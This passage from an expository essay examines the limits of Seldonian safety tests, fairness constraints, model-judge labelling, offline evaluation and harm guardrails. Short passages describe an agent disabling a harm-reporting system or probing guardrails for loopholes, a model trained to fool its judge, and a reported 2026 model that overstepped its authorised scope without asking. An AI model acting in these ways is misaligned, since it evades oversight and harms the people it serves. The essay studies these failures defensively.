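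Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the records also show what each man would choose. The 30% who would avoid the treatment are certain to die if they get it, while only 30% of them die without it. The 70% who would choose it are certain to die without it, and 30% of them die with it. Comparing average results within each group therefore reveals the danger, and which men to leave untreated, without considering what would have happened to a particular man.

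They prove that this agreement is general. If the experiment and the records describe the same population, a counterfactual analysis can be used to prove that some harm exists exactly when an ordinary comparison shows that one of the two groups does worse on average. The result is about whether harm can be detected, not how much there is. It doesn't help with treatments 1 and 2, where neither kind of analysis would prove from outcome data that treatment 2 harms anyone.

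### Harm as a population rate

Users of Seldonian algorithms can avoid most of these difficulties by defining g as a rate. In the insulin example, the algorithm estimates how common low blood sugar is under each policy, so the user doesn't have to decide what would have happened to a particular patient on a particular day.

The theorem about benefit and harm shows exactly what this leaves out. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the change in its rate is

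g = (share harmed) − (share helped)

A new insulin policy that prevents low blood sugar on 10% of days and causes it on a different 10% has a g of zero, so it counts as safe, just as a policy that changes nothing would. If the two sets of days belong to different patients, the new policy causes low blood sugar in some patients who never had it before.

Separate constraints for different groups can catch part of this. In the trial with the genetic marker, the recovery rate rose overall but fell from 80% to 60% among carriers, and a lower limit on the carriers' rate would have blocked the treatment for them. Such constraints still miss cases where some people gain at the expense of others and no available record distinguishes them.

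It is reasonable to stop there when choosing a policy, because nobody could use the missing information to treat those people differently. This is less satisfactory for a patient who wants to know whether the treatment injured them. It is also less satisfactory for a doctor who believes that causing a death is worse than allowing one, because the doctor can define that harm precisely but has no way to recognise it.

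### Definitions that conflict

Some harms are easy to measure, but an algorithm can't avoid all of them at once. UMass Amherst links to a talk on 21 definitions of fairness and warns that no algorithm can satisfy several of the common ones simultaneously.

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. There are 100 applicants in each of two groups. In group A 50 would default, and in group B 20 would. The bank wants to treat the groups fairly and considers two definitions:

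- Equal error rates. People who would repay should be equally likely to get a flag in both groups, and so should people who would default.
- Calibration. A flag should mean the same thing in both groups, so the same share of flagged applicants should default. The same must hold for applicants without a flag.

Suppose the classifier has the same error rates in both groups, flagging 80% of the people who would default and 20% of the people who would repay. In group A it flags 40 people who would default and 10 who would repay, so 80% of the flags are right. In group B it flags 16 of each, so only 50% are right. If a bank rejects everyone with a flag, half of the people it rejects from group B would have repaid.

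The bank could reduce the number of wrong flags in group B from 16 to 4. Then 80% of the flags would be right in both groups. But the bank would flag 5% of the group B applicants who would repay and 20% of those in group A, so applicants who would repay would be four times as likely to lose a loan if they were in group A.

More data can't resolve this. If b is the share of a group that would default, t the share of those people who get a flag, and f the share of the others who do, then the odds that a flagged person would default are

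b / (1 − b) × t / f

If the error rates are equal, both groups have the same t and f, but the first factor is 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B, so the odds can't match. A similar formula holds for people who aren't flagged. When the groups' default rates differ, only a classifier that is always right or always wrong can satisfy both definitions exactly.

Allowing some difference between the groups reduces the conflict. If the classifier still flagged 80% of the people who would default, but 90% of its flags were right in each group, it would wrongly flag about 9% of the people in group A who would repay and 2% of those in group B. Among the people it didn't flag, 18% would default in group A and 5% in group B. A bank that tolerated gaps of up to 15 percentage points could accept both differences. If the classifier were less accurate or the tolerance tighter, a Seldonian algorithm given both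 definitions would have to return No Solution Found (NSF), however many records it had.

The bank can't tell from NSF alone whether to collect more data or give up one of its demands, and choosing which demand to give up is not a statistical question. Each demand puts one group at a real disadvantage. Someone who looks at rejected applicants will notice the unfairness to group B under equal error rates, while someone who looks at people who would have repaid will notice the unfairness to group A under calibration.

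### Labelling at scale

A researcher can label a few hundred days of blood sugar readings by hand, but few organisations could pay people to read all the answers a language model gives, which may number in the millions. Developers therefore often use another model as a judge, much as Chittepu and colleagues used a learned cost model in their safety test.

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used model judges in *SpecEval* to check whether language models follow their developers' published rules. They took 118 rules from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had a model write test questions for each. They kept 20 questions per rule and collected answers from 16 models. A judge then decided whether each answer complied, using the rule and examples of good and bad answers.

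In the main test, each developer's own model judged compliance with that developer's rules. The compliance rates were about 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. These figures measure consistency between a company's rules, its model's answers and its model's judgements. A model that misunderstands a rule could break it and then approve its own answer. The researchers also averaged the scores of three judges from different companies and got similar results. This makes simple favouritism less likely, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that all three judges share.

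One of OpenAI's rules shows how such a mistake can arise. It requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice, without explaining in detail what the advice is for. Most models scored badly on this rule. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that they had marked answers down for being too helpful. In one example, the judges counted instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) as a violation, although CPR can save the life of someone whose heart has stopped.

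Ahmed and colleagues blame both the wording of the rule and judges that followed it too literally. Read strictly, the rule does seem to forbid giving CPR instructions, so a judge that followed it more closely would not have solved the problem. Most people would see at once that explaining CPR in an emergency is not the harm the rule was meant to prevent. This supports Thomas and colleagues on one point, because labelling examples can be more reliable than writing a definition. But it also means a model judge working from a written definition may not label examples as the definition's author would.

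Ahmed and colleagues found a rule about form easier to evaluate. OpenAI wanted refusals to be short and free of preaching, and the length of a refusal, like a blood sugar level, can be read from the record. In one example, all the judges agreed that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied and that models from Google and Anthropic did not.

Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier research in which model judges agreed closely with people, particularly when choosing the better of two answers. But a safety test has to count harmful answers, so the judge must assess each answer separately, and its mistakes directly affect g.

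Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are harmful and the user accepts at most 4.5%. Suppose also that the judge misses 40% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will then flag just under 4% of all answers, 3% correctly and about 1% by mistake. The safety test would probably return NSF with a few hundred answers, because its margin of error is too wide, but with a million it would almost certainly approve the chatbot. The proof limits errors caused by an unlucky sample, but this error comes from the judge's wrong labels.

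The user can correct for this if people check some of the judge's work. Once the user knows how often the judge misses harmful answers and how often it flags harmless ones, they can calculate that a flag rate just under 4% corresponds to a true rate of 5%. Because harmful answers are rare, people would have to read about 2,000 randomly chosen answers to see how the judge handles 100 harmful ones, and they would need to agree with one another about which are harmful.

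They would also have to repeat the check for each new chatbot. A judge that misses 40% of one model's harmful answers may miss more of another's, especially if a developer has trained the second model to score well with that judge. That training rewards harmful answers that the judge overlooks just as much as harmless ones.

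## Whether data can replace knowledge of the problem

Even if the harm measure captures exactly what the user wants to avoid and every case is labelled correctly, whether a guarantee holds still depends on the data. Chittepu and colleagues write that Seldonian algorithms are valuable partly because they don't require knowledge of the distribution the data came from. They are right that the user doesn't need to know the distribution's shape, but the safety test also relies on assumptions about how the data was collected and what will happen after the test. The data can confirm only some of these assumptions.

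### Five assumptions about the records

| The test assumes that | The records can show | Someone still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases come from the conditions of use | Whether conditions changed during collection | Whether they will change afterwards |
| Cases are independent | Some links, such as repeated patients | Which cases share a hidden cause |
| Harm has a largest possible size | The largest harm so far | The largest harm that could happen |
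| The records are accurate | Some contradictions | How many false entries remain |
| The old policy tried the new policy's actions | How often it took each action | What the decision-makers took into account, if nobody logged the probabilities |

The entries in the last column are knowledge of the problem. How much they matter depends on the task.

The test assumes that the records are independent. The hospital's classifier passed with 40 missed tumours in 2,000 records because the upper bound on its miss rate was 4.7%. If those records were ten scans each from 200 patients, and the classifier either caught a patient's tumour on every scan or missed it on every scan, the hospital would have only 200 independent cases. The upper bound would then be about 10.7%, and the classifier would fail.

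The size of harm is automatically limited when each case is classed as either harmful or harmless, but not when harm is measured in money. A trading error that costs $1 billion and happens on one day in a million adds $1,000 to the average daily loss, but 1,000 days of records will almost certainly not include it. No statistical test can rule out such an error from those records alone. The user has to know that a loss of that size can't happen, for example because the trading account holds only $1 million.

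The last assumption, which Jiang and Xie (2025) call coverage in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, matters when the records come from an earlier policy. For example, a bank that has always refused applicants below a certain income has no records of how they would have handled a loan. Organisations can obtain coverage by making some decisions at random. Jiang and Xie note that companies often do this when recommending content or products, but a hospital can hardly give its patients random doses.

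### Harms too rare to count

Even perfect records may be too few. If a policy causes harm in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a clean record is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hospital therefore needs about three million patient-days without a fatal overdose to certify that an insulin policy causes one on at most one patient-day in a million. Collecting that much data would take 1,000 patients a little over eight years.

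With Hoeffding's inequality, the hospital would need about 1.5 × 10¹² days. The inequality's margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a limit ten times as strict takes a hundred times as much data, compared with ten times as much for the exact calculation.

Three million days are enough only if none of them contains a fatal overdose. A policy that causes one every two million days on average is twice as safe as the limit requires, but it has only about a 22% chance of causing none in three million days. With 30 million days, the hospital could allow up to 20 overdoses, and this policy would pass about 92% of the time.

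Knowledge can replace much of this data. For example, an insulin pump might be designed so that it can overdose a patient only if its sensor and its alarm fail on the same day. If the two failures are independent, engineers need to show only that each happens on at most one day in a thousand, because the chance of both on a given day is then at most one in a million. Testing each part for about 3,700 days without a failure would show this with 95% confidence overall. That is 7,400 days instead of three million, but separate tests of the two parts can't show that the failures are independent, and a flat battery might stop both at once.

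Another way to get millions of cases is to simulate them. *SMC-ES* (2026) describes an algorithm that designs control policies and certifies, with confidence 1 − δ, that at most a fraction ε of scenarios lead to a safety violation or to performance below a stated level. The algorithm draws its scenarios from a modelled environment, so a stricter limit requires more computing time rather than more years of patients' records. But the reliability of the guarantee depends on how accurately the model represents rare events.

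### Many decisions in a row

A user can judge a new policy on old records through importance sampling, which weights each record by the product of the likelihood ratios at every step. If the new policy can make each action up to twice as likely, the weight on a 20-step record can reach 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

Large weights also widen the margin that Hoeffding's inequality adds. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) uses a version in which the margin is proportional to b, the largest value a weighted measurement can take. The number of records needed for a given margin grows with the square of b, so a margin of five percentage points requires about 600 records when b is 1 but roughly 660 trillion when b is about a million.

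Importance weights always average 1, so very large ones must be rare. Jiang and Xie use this to get a better bound from Bernstein's inequality, and the number of records required then grows in proportion to b instead of its square. The 20-step task still needs about 2.5 billion records, and each further step doubles that number. Jiang and Xie call this growth the "curse of horizon".

A task with only one situation and two actions illustrates this. The old policy tosses a coin at each of 20 steps, while the new policy always takes the first action. Only about one record in a million matches the new policy throughout. That record gets a weight of about a million, and every other record gets a weight of zero. With 100,000 records, there is a 91% chance that none matches, and the estimated harm is then zero however dangerous the new policy is. Hoeffding's inequality would add an enormous margin,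 so the new policy would fail, but an approximate t-test would add no margin because the data show no variation, and the new policy would pass.

The danger can be hard to spot from the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a worked example in which the variance of the weights rises from 2.8 for four steps to 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64. Yet an estimate from 100,000 simulated records put the variance for 64 steps below the variance for 32, because the records with the huge weights were too rare to appear in the simulation.

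#### Ways to shorten the calculation

Jiang and Xie point out that the coin-toss task is actually easy. The 100,000 records contain about a million uses of the first action, which is plenty to measure its effects. The user can pool all these uses because the situation never changes. More generally, the records are much more informative if the task is Markov, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action.

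Whether a task is Markov depends on what the records include. A drug may stay in the body for days, so the effect of today's dose can depend on yesterday's. If each record includes the amount of drug in the blood, an analyst may be able to treat the steps separately. If it doesn't, treating them separately can badly underestimate the harm from twenty doses in a row. So somebody has to know enough about the drug to record the right quantity.

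According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), researchers generally can't avoid the exponential growth without extra assumptions when a task has very many possible situations. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) belongs to a recent line of research that avoids it by considering only policies "adjacent" to the one in use. If no action becomes more than 5% more likely at any step, the weight after 20 steps can't exceed 2.7. The cap in Conformal Policy Control serves a similar purpose. With either approach, the user can't evaluate a large improvement.

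The diabetes experiment by Thomas and colleagues also kept the weights small by treating each day as a separate record with a single choice of dosing rules. This works if one day's rules have little effect on the next day's blood sugar.

Chittepu and colleagues needed no weights, because a language model's answer to a test prompt harms nobody until someone acts on it. But the test then has to rely on judgements of harm based on the text, before there are any consequences to record.

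*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) presents a method that predicts a range for a policy's long-run results without assuming a particular probability distribution. Its theorems show that the range can be wrong in proportion to the errors in the estimated weights and in a learned model of future results. Using longer stretches of real records makes the method depend less on the learned model but makes the weights harder to estimate.

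### When the population changes

The employer who predicts aptitude from résumés needs to make only one decision per applicant, and the harm is common enough to measure. Suppose a safe line has passed the safety test, and a coaching company then teaches applicants from group B to write résumés that score half a point higher. The line is no longer safe, although the test was correct for the applicants it used.

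Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, extend the Seldonian approach to one kind of change, in which some groups become more or less common. The user has to state two things:

1. Which attribute will shift, such as age, sex or race.
2. The new share of each group, or an interval that contains it.

The algorithm reweights the old records to match the new population before it runs the safety test. If the user gives intervals, the algorithm searches within them for the mix that produces the highest upper bound on harm, and the candidate has to pass the test for that mix.

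A classifier might miss 2% of malignant tumours in younger patients and 8% in patients over 60. If 30% of the malignant tumours in the records are from patients over 60, the overall miss rate is 3.8%, below the hospital's limit of 5%. If the hospital expects that share to be between 25% and 45%, the worst case is 45%, where each older patient's record counts one and a half times and the miss rate is 4.7%. The classifier can still pass if there are enough records. If the share turned out to be 60%, the miss rate would be 5.6%, and the hospital's guarantee wouldn't apply because it only covered shares up to 45%.

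Giguere and colleagues assume that nothing changes within each group. If a new scanner raises the miss rate for older patients from 8% to 12%, the classifier can exceed the limit even if the hospital stated the age mix correctly. The coaching company causes the same problem for the employer because it changes the scores within group B without changing the number of applicants.

The researchers tested their algorithm on census records of 48,842 Americans and on the Brazilian student records that Thomas and colleagues had used. In the census task, classifiers had to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year while staying within fairness limits concerning race, and the shift was in the proportions of men and women. Earlier algorithms, including Seldonian ones, sometimes exceeded the limits after the shift, while the new algorithm's classifiers did not. With enough data, they were also as accurate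 as classifiers without a fairness guarantee.

However, Giguere and colleagues created the shifts by resampling the records, so that the user's statements about the shift were always true. They did this to separate failures of the algorithm from mistakes by the user. The results are therefore good evidence for the algorithm, but no evidence that users can predict how a population will change. The researchers also warn that the guarantee may fail if the stated intervals are wrong or the groups change internally.

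#### Guarantees that need less information about the shift

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, remove the need to state the new proportions. If r₀ and r₁ are the shares of two groups that receive a favourable prediction, and π is the second group's share of the population, the overall share is

r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀)

In their example, r₀ is 80% and r₁ is 40%, so the overall share can range from 40% to 80%, depending on the population. If the two rates are equal, π has no effect. A classifier that treats the groups alike by this definition will therefore do so in every mix of the two, and the user doesn't have to predict the mix.

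The hospital could use the same reasoning. A classifier that misses at most 5% of tumours in each age group misses at most 5% in any mixture of them. The hospital would need enough records to test each group separately, and the classifier that misses 8% of tumours in older patients would fail. But Taturyan and colleagues also assume that the relationship between people's characteristics and outcomes stays the same within each group.

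*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) allows changes within groups as well, as long as the total change stays within a limit. It calculates how much fairness could then deteriorate, whatever caused the change. In its example, which uses income data from US states, a classifier trained on 2014 data could become less accurate and less fair by 2018. The user no longer has to know what will change but does have to know by how much, and past changes are only a rough guide.

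Chandak and colleagues have also extended Seldonian algorithms to environments that change over time, as *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) notes. Old data are informative about a changing environment only if the change follows some pattern, so the user needs grounds to expect the pattern to continue.

### Harm that takes years to appear

A bank's decision can look fair when it is made and still leave people worse off later. Earlier methods for limiting these delayed effects required a formula for how a decision affects someone's future. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, replace the formula with records of what happened to people after an earlier classifier's decisions. In their example, a bank looks up applicants' savings rates two years after deciding on their loans.

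The harm measure is g = τ − (average later outcome for the protected group), where τ might be the group's average under the old classifier. Suppose the old classifier approved half of a group of borderline applicants at random. Two years later, those without a loan save 5% of their income, while those with one save 3%, because many struggle with the repayments. The group's average, τ, is 4%. The weighted records predict an average of 3.4% under a new classifier that approves 80% of similar applicants, although it looks more generous. The harm measure is 0.6 percentage points, which is above zero, so the new classifier is unsafe.

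Nobody had to explain why the loans reduced savings, so data clearly replaced knowledge here, on a subject with few reliable formulas. But the method needs an old classifier that sometimes made the decisions the new one would make. It also assumes that a decision has the same effect whichever classifier makes it. That assumption could fail if the new classifier approves many more people. For example, a loan for a café may help its owner if nobody else gets one, but if fifty people in the same town do, most of them may go bankrupt.

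The delay also means relying on old data. If a bank collects three years of decisions and waits two years for the last results, its evidence is up to five years old, and the new classifier's own effects will take another two years to appear. Weber and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the world hasn't changed since the data was collected, and they concede that this may be an unnatural assumption for long-term effects. Users could instead measure something that appears sooner, such as missed payments in the first three months. According to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, such substitutes generally require strong assumptions that can be hard to verify. Here, users would have to know how early missed payments relate to savings two years later.

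### False records

Ozisik and Thomas studied what happens when some of the records are false, through tampering or by accident. They mention handwritten notes from a busy intensive care unit, a wrongly configured insulin pump and car sensors that fail in bad weather. They found that a single false record could void the guarantee of several Seldonian methods, mostly because one false record with a large weight can count for more than all the genuine ones.

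Ozisik and Thomas tested this in a small navigation task and in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with 1,500 genuine records each. In both, the new policy was worse than the baseline, so it should have failed the safety test. With one common way of calculating the weights, the policy passed after they added one false record, while with another they had to add 49, about 3% of the data. They caution that this doesn't make the second method more robust in general. The first gives more accurate estimates, so its result was already closer to the threshold for passing.

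Their remedy is to cap the weights, which limits the influence of any one record. In one diabetes experiment, it then took 65 false records to defeat the test instead of one. The cap also reduces the influence of genuine records that favour the new policy, so the algorithm keeps the baseline more often.

To set the cap, the user has to state the largest number of false records the data might contain. If the true number is higher, the guarantee may fail. Ozisik and Thomas suggest using the known error rates of the software that prepares the data, which works for routine mistakes but less well for a deliberate attack.

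Deleting suspicious records isn't a safe alternative because, as Ozisik and Thomas point out, a genuine rare event can look just like a false record. A hospital that deletes every implausible blood sugar reading may lose the only evidence of a fatal overdose. Only someone who understands the sensor and the patient can tell which readings to keep.

### What the user still has to know

Companies do use weighted records outside simulators, but in the industrial applications Jiang and Xie mention, each record contains a single decision, so the weights can't multiply. Thomas, Giguere, Chittepu and their colleagues ran their experiments on simulators or existing data sets. The results support the claim that the safety tests work when their assumptions hold, but are little evidence of how often those assumptions hold in a working hospital or bank.

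Data remove the demand that the 2017 objection was about, because none of the five assumptions requires the user to know which solutions are safe. A hospital with good reason to believe that next year's patients will resemble last year's can rely on that to test any classifier, including types nobody has invented yet. Its doctors can also judge whether their patients are changing much better than they can judge a million network weights.

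When a harm is frequent, results from a single decision and occurs under stable conditions, the user needs little knowledge beyond the data. The user needs more when they have to say which faults are independent, what a record must include so that its steps can be separated, or how a population will change. Answering these questions means describing how the environment works, as the builder of a world model does. A fatal insulin overdose is rare, can build up over several doses, and depends on a body that changes with age, so data alone are least adequate for the harm that a diabetes clinic most needs to prevent.

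## Harms that nobody listed

A diabetes clinic at least knows that it wants to prevent fatal overdoses. But Thomas and colleagues admit that their framework does not protect against harms the user never considered. Using more data or a smaller δ does not change that.

A constraint can even push an algorithm towards a harm that nobody measured. Suppose a hospital wants a robot to deliver supplies at night as fast as possible, and accepts at most a 0.5% chance per delivery that it bumps into someone. The robot has three options:

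| Option | Minutes per delivery | Chance of a collision | Patients woken per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor, full speed | 6 | 2% | 0 |
| Main corridor, half speed | 11 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Through the wards | 7 | 0.3% | 12 |

Nobody thought to record the last column. Without the limit on collisions, the robot would race down the corridor and wake no one. The limit rules that out, so an algorithm that picks the fastest remaining option sends the robot through the wards. This policy meets the collision limit, so a safety test will certify it, given enough records. Once patients complain, the hospital can add a limit on waking them, but the algorithm will then pick the next-fastest option, which may have its own side effect.

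Staying close to a baseline gives some protection against harms that nobody has listed, because it limits how much more likely any choice can become. Conformal Policy Control loses this protection when it uses records of a listed harm to justify moving further from the baseline. For example, the ward route has a good collision record, so the method could let the robot use it far more often.

### Penalising side effects

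Impact measures are meant to keep the world, rather than the policy, close to a reference. They penalise the agent for changing the world, or for losing options, compared with some reference course of events. The designer doesn't have to list everything that should stay as it is.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how much harder it has become for the agent to bring about each possible state of the world:

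d = average over all states x of max( 0, R(s′, x) − R(s, x) )

s is the current state and s′ is the state in the reference course. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 0 if the agent can never reach x, and higher the sooner it can. The agent maximises its reward minus β times d, where β sets how heavily lost options are penalised.

A storeroom where a robot can stand in ten places and a glass jar is either whole or broken has 20 possible states. If travel time doesn't matter, the robot can reach all 20 while the jar is whole but only ten once it is broken. Breaking the jar therefore incurs a penalty of β/2, even though the designer never mentioned the jar.

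Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look at goals instead of states. They give the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = sum over goals i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal i after taking action a in state s. Because of the absolute value, gains count as well as losses. This measure therefore penalises a robot for picking up a master key, which helps with many goals, whereas relative reachability ignores it because the robot has lost no options. In small grid worlds, randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent cautious. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later reported in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that a single random goal prevented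 many side effects in larger simulated worlds.

Much depends on the reference that the penalty uses. If it is the world as the robot first found it, the penalty also covers changes that other people make, so the robot might stop a nurse from using the last bandage. The designer could instead use what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start. But suppose the robot catches a runaway trolley at the top of the stairs. Without the robot, the trolley would be in pieces, so if every difference counts, the robot can lower its penalty by pushing the trolley down after all. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, because a rescued trolley is then intact in the reference too.

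But doing nothing can be a bad reference. For a car on a motorway, it means letting go of the steering wheel. Somebody has to pick a default that suits the task, as with counterfactual harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for using impact regularizers to avoid negative side effects*, found unsolved problems in choosing the reference, the measure of difference and the weight of the penalty.

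Relative reachability barely penalises the hospital robot for waking patients, because they usually fall asleep again and the robot loses almost no options. It would also barely penalise causing pain that leaves no trace. But it does penalise using up a bandage, because that is irreversible, even though bandages are meant to be used up.

Neither method comes with a behaviour guarantee, because both use penalties. A user could instead set a limit on impact and treat it as a harm measure g, which a safety test could check. But estimating what an agent could still achieve after each action needs either a world model or a lot of data about actions the agent didn't take.

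### Caution across several readings

Impact measures ignore what people want. The hospital could instead give a broad instruction, such as "don't disturb patients", and have a computer consider several possible meanings of the instruction. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail of this kind, which checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high.

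They compare the problem to a committee in which one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A vote could overrule that member, so it is safer to listen to whichever member predicts the most harm, provided their theory is plausible. A theory here can cover both how the world works and what counts as harm. Its probability depends on how plausible it seemed beforehand (its prior probability) and on how well it has predicted the records since.

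The guardrail works as follows:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
3. Block the action if any theory that remains gives harm a probability above the user's limit.

Suppose the hospital's limit is 10% and its instruction can be read in three ways. The last two columns show how likely each action is to break the instruction under each reading.

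| Reading of "don't disturb patients" | Probability of reading | Ward route | Bringing medicine to a bedside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Don't touch them or get in their way | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| B. Don't wake them | 8% | 60% | 3% |
| C. Don't enter a room with a patient in it | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted average | | 7.7% | 3.1% |

A guardrail that used the average would allow both actions. With α at 5%, the cautious rule drops reading C but keeps A and B, since B's 8% is more than 5% of 98%. It then blocks the ward route because of reading B and allows the bedside delivery, which is probably what the hospital wants.

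#### What the bound requires

The bound of Bengio and colleagues says that with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

Pr(harm under the true theory) ≤ highest Pr(harm) among the theories that remain

This holds if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability. The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's current probability, a quantity that never rises on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is therefore at most one in 20. So with 95% probability, the true theory always keeps more than a twentieth of its prior probability, which is enough for it to remain after step 2. The records don't have to be independent.

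In the hospital, if all three readings started with a probability of one third, a guarantee with δ at 5% would require α below about 1.7%. Reading C then still counts, and the robot can't bring anyone their medicine. With α at 5%, the bedside delivery goes ahead, but the theorem doesn't support a δ of 15% or less. The hospital can ease this trade-off by collecting evidence. If nurses label a few bedside deliveries as acceptable, reading C soon becomes too improbable to count.

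Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent records. It multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that theory gives to harm, then uses only the theory with the highest product. This is reading B for the ward route and C for the bedside delivery, so the rule blocks both. Its guarantee begins only after "enough" records, and the theorem gives no number.

One test of these guardrails used a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which too high a reward causes an explosion and ends the game. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but also earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were common. At values in between, its results resembled those of a guardrail that averages over the theories. A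 guarantee with δ at 5% would need α below about 0.00005 in this game, so the settings with a useful guarantee also block almost every action.

The limit on each action's risk also has to be far stricter than it might seem, because the risk accumulates. With a limit of 10%, explosions were common even when the researchers gave the guardrail the true theory. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of causing an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

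#### When the right reading is missing

The bound assumes that the true theory has a prior probability above zero. If the hospital had left out reading B, A would have a probability of about 98% and C about 2%. With α at 5%, only A would remain after step 2, and the robot would go through the wards. Further records can't correct the omission, because a reading with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

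In their later proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues concede that no feasible amount of computing could ensure that it considers every valid theory. They compare the search to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They suggest including every theory human scientists have already proposed, so that at least no known theory is missing. The proposal also words the rule differently, so that it would block an action if the probability of violating at least one plausible interpretation is above a threshold.

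This approach still does better than a list of harms, because a reading can be very broad. If one reading is "don't do anything the patients would object to", nobody has to write "don't wake patients". But somebody then has to supply evidence about what patients object to, and the 2024 paper leaves designing a source of that evidence to future work.

As long as every harm gets reported, even accurate records can't distinguish "avoid harm" from "avoid reports of harm", because the two readings give the same answers. An agent guided only by the second reading could satisfy it by disabling the reporting system. If α is small enough, the cautious rule very probably keeps both readings, and the guardrail can block the first attempt to disable the system if the "avoid harm" reading counts tampering as harm.

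An agent might also search for weaknesses in the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues expect capable systems to look for convoluted interpretations that get round a safety rule, so they propose rejecting requests that rest on contradictory or nearly impossible premises. They say more research is needed to find out whether any such guardrail could guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals.

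### Specifications that stop fitting

Specifications can fail even when one user has clear and settled wishes, because a small mistake in writing them down can matter a great deal once an algorithm optimises what is written. If developers train a chatbot to say things people approve of, it may flatter those people's opinions. Some boundaries between safe and harmful uses are also hard to draw. The same laboratory protocol can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and a person with bad intentions can divide a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. When a system affects many people, they will disagree about what it should do, and a vote can choose a rule without ending the disagreement.

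Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that these difficulties go deeper than careless drafting. The argument combines three problems from philosophy:

- Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Someone may prefer an answer out of conviction, on a whim or because they misread it, and the record looks the same.
- Some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common scale on which to rank them.
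- A capable system changes the world for which people wrote its specification. An assistant told to obtain consent might become so trusted that users approve things they would otherwise have refused. It would still obtain their approval, but approval would no longer mean what the authors of the rule had in mind.

Spizzirri claims that the known remedies undermine one another. Collecting more data about choices, for example, doesn't help if the choices reflect values that can't be ranked. The problem arises when a specification stops changing in response to the activity it governs. Regular retraining isn't enough on this view, because it only replaces one fixed target with another. The system would have to keep revising its values, and the concepts behind them, through continuing contact with people.

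Much of this doesn't apply to behavioural constraints. A clinic that limits low blood sugar states its wish directly instead of inferring it from anyone's choices. It also doesn't need a common scale for all values, because it can set a separate limit for each harm. If the limits conflict, a Seldonian algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF) and people have to decide what to give up. The third problem does apply, since nobody can write a limit for a kind of harm that doesn't exist yet. Spizzirri also cites Yao's flawed claim that safe policies have measure zero as support.

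Spizzirri doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail, and calls the prediction an "empirical wager, not a logical certainty". Fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside, which would include most of the uses Thomas and colleagues have in mind. Spizzirri also admits that "open specification" may be only a placeholder for a solution, and that values that keep changing could drift away from human ones or be manipulated. Supervising the changes might also require a fixed specification, which would bring the problem back.

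### An agent that goes beyond its task

A user who can't list every harm can instead list what an agent may do and require it to ask before doing anything else. In principle, this covers harms that nobody foresaw. The approach matters most for general-purpose agents, which can use so many tools that no list of forbidden actions could be complete.

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of one such model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, or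 used outside tools when this was unsafe.

The model had meanwhile become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain found it hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. This resembles the case of the hospital robot, which stayed within its collision limit in a way that woke patients. But OpenAI still planned to investigate why the model had become worse at respecting limits, so the reports don't establish that training for persistence was the cause.

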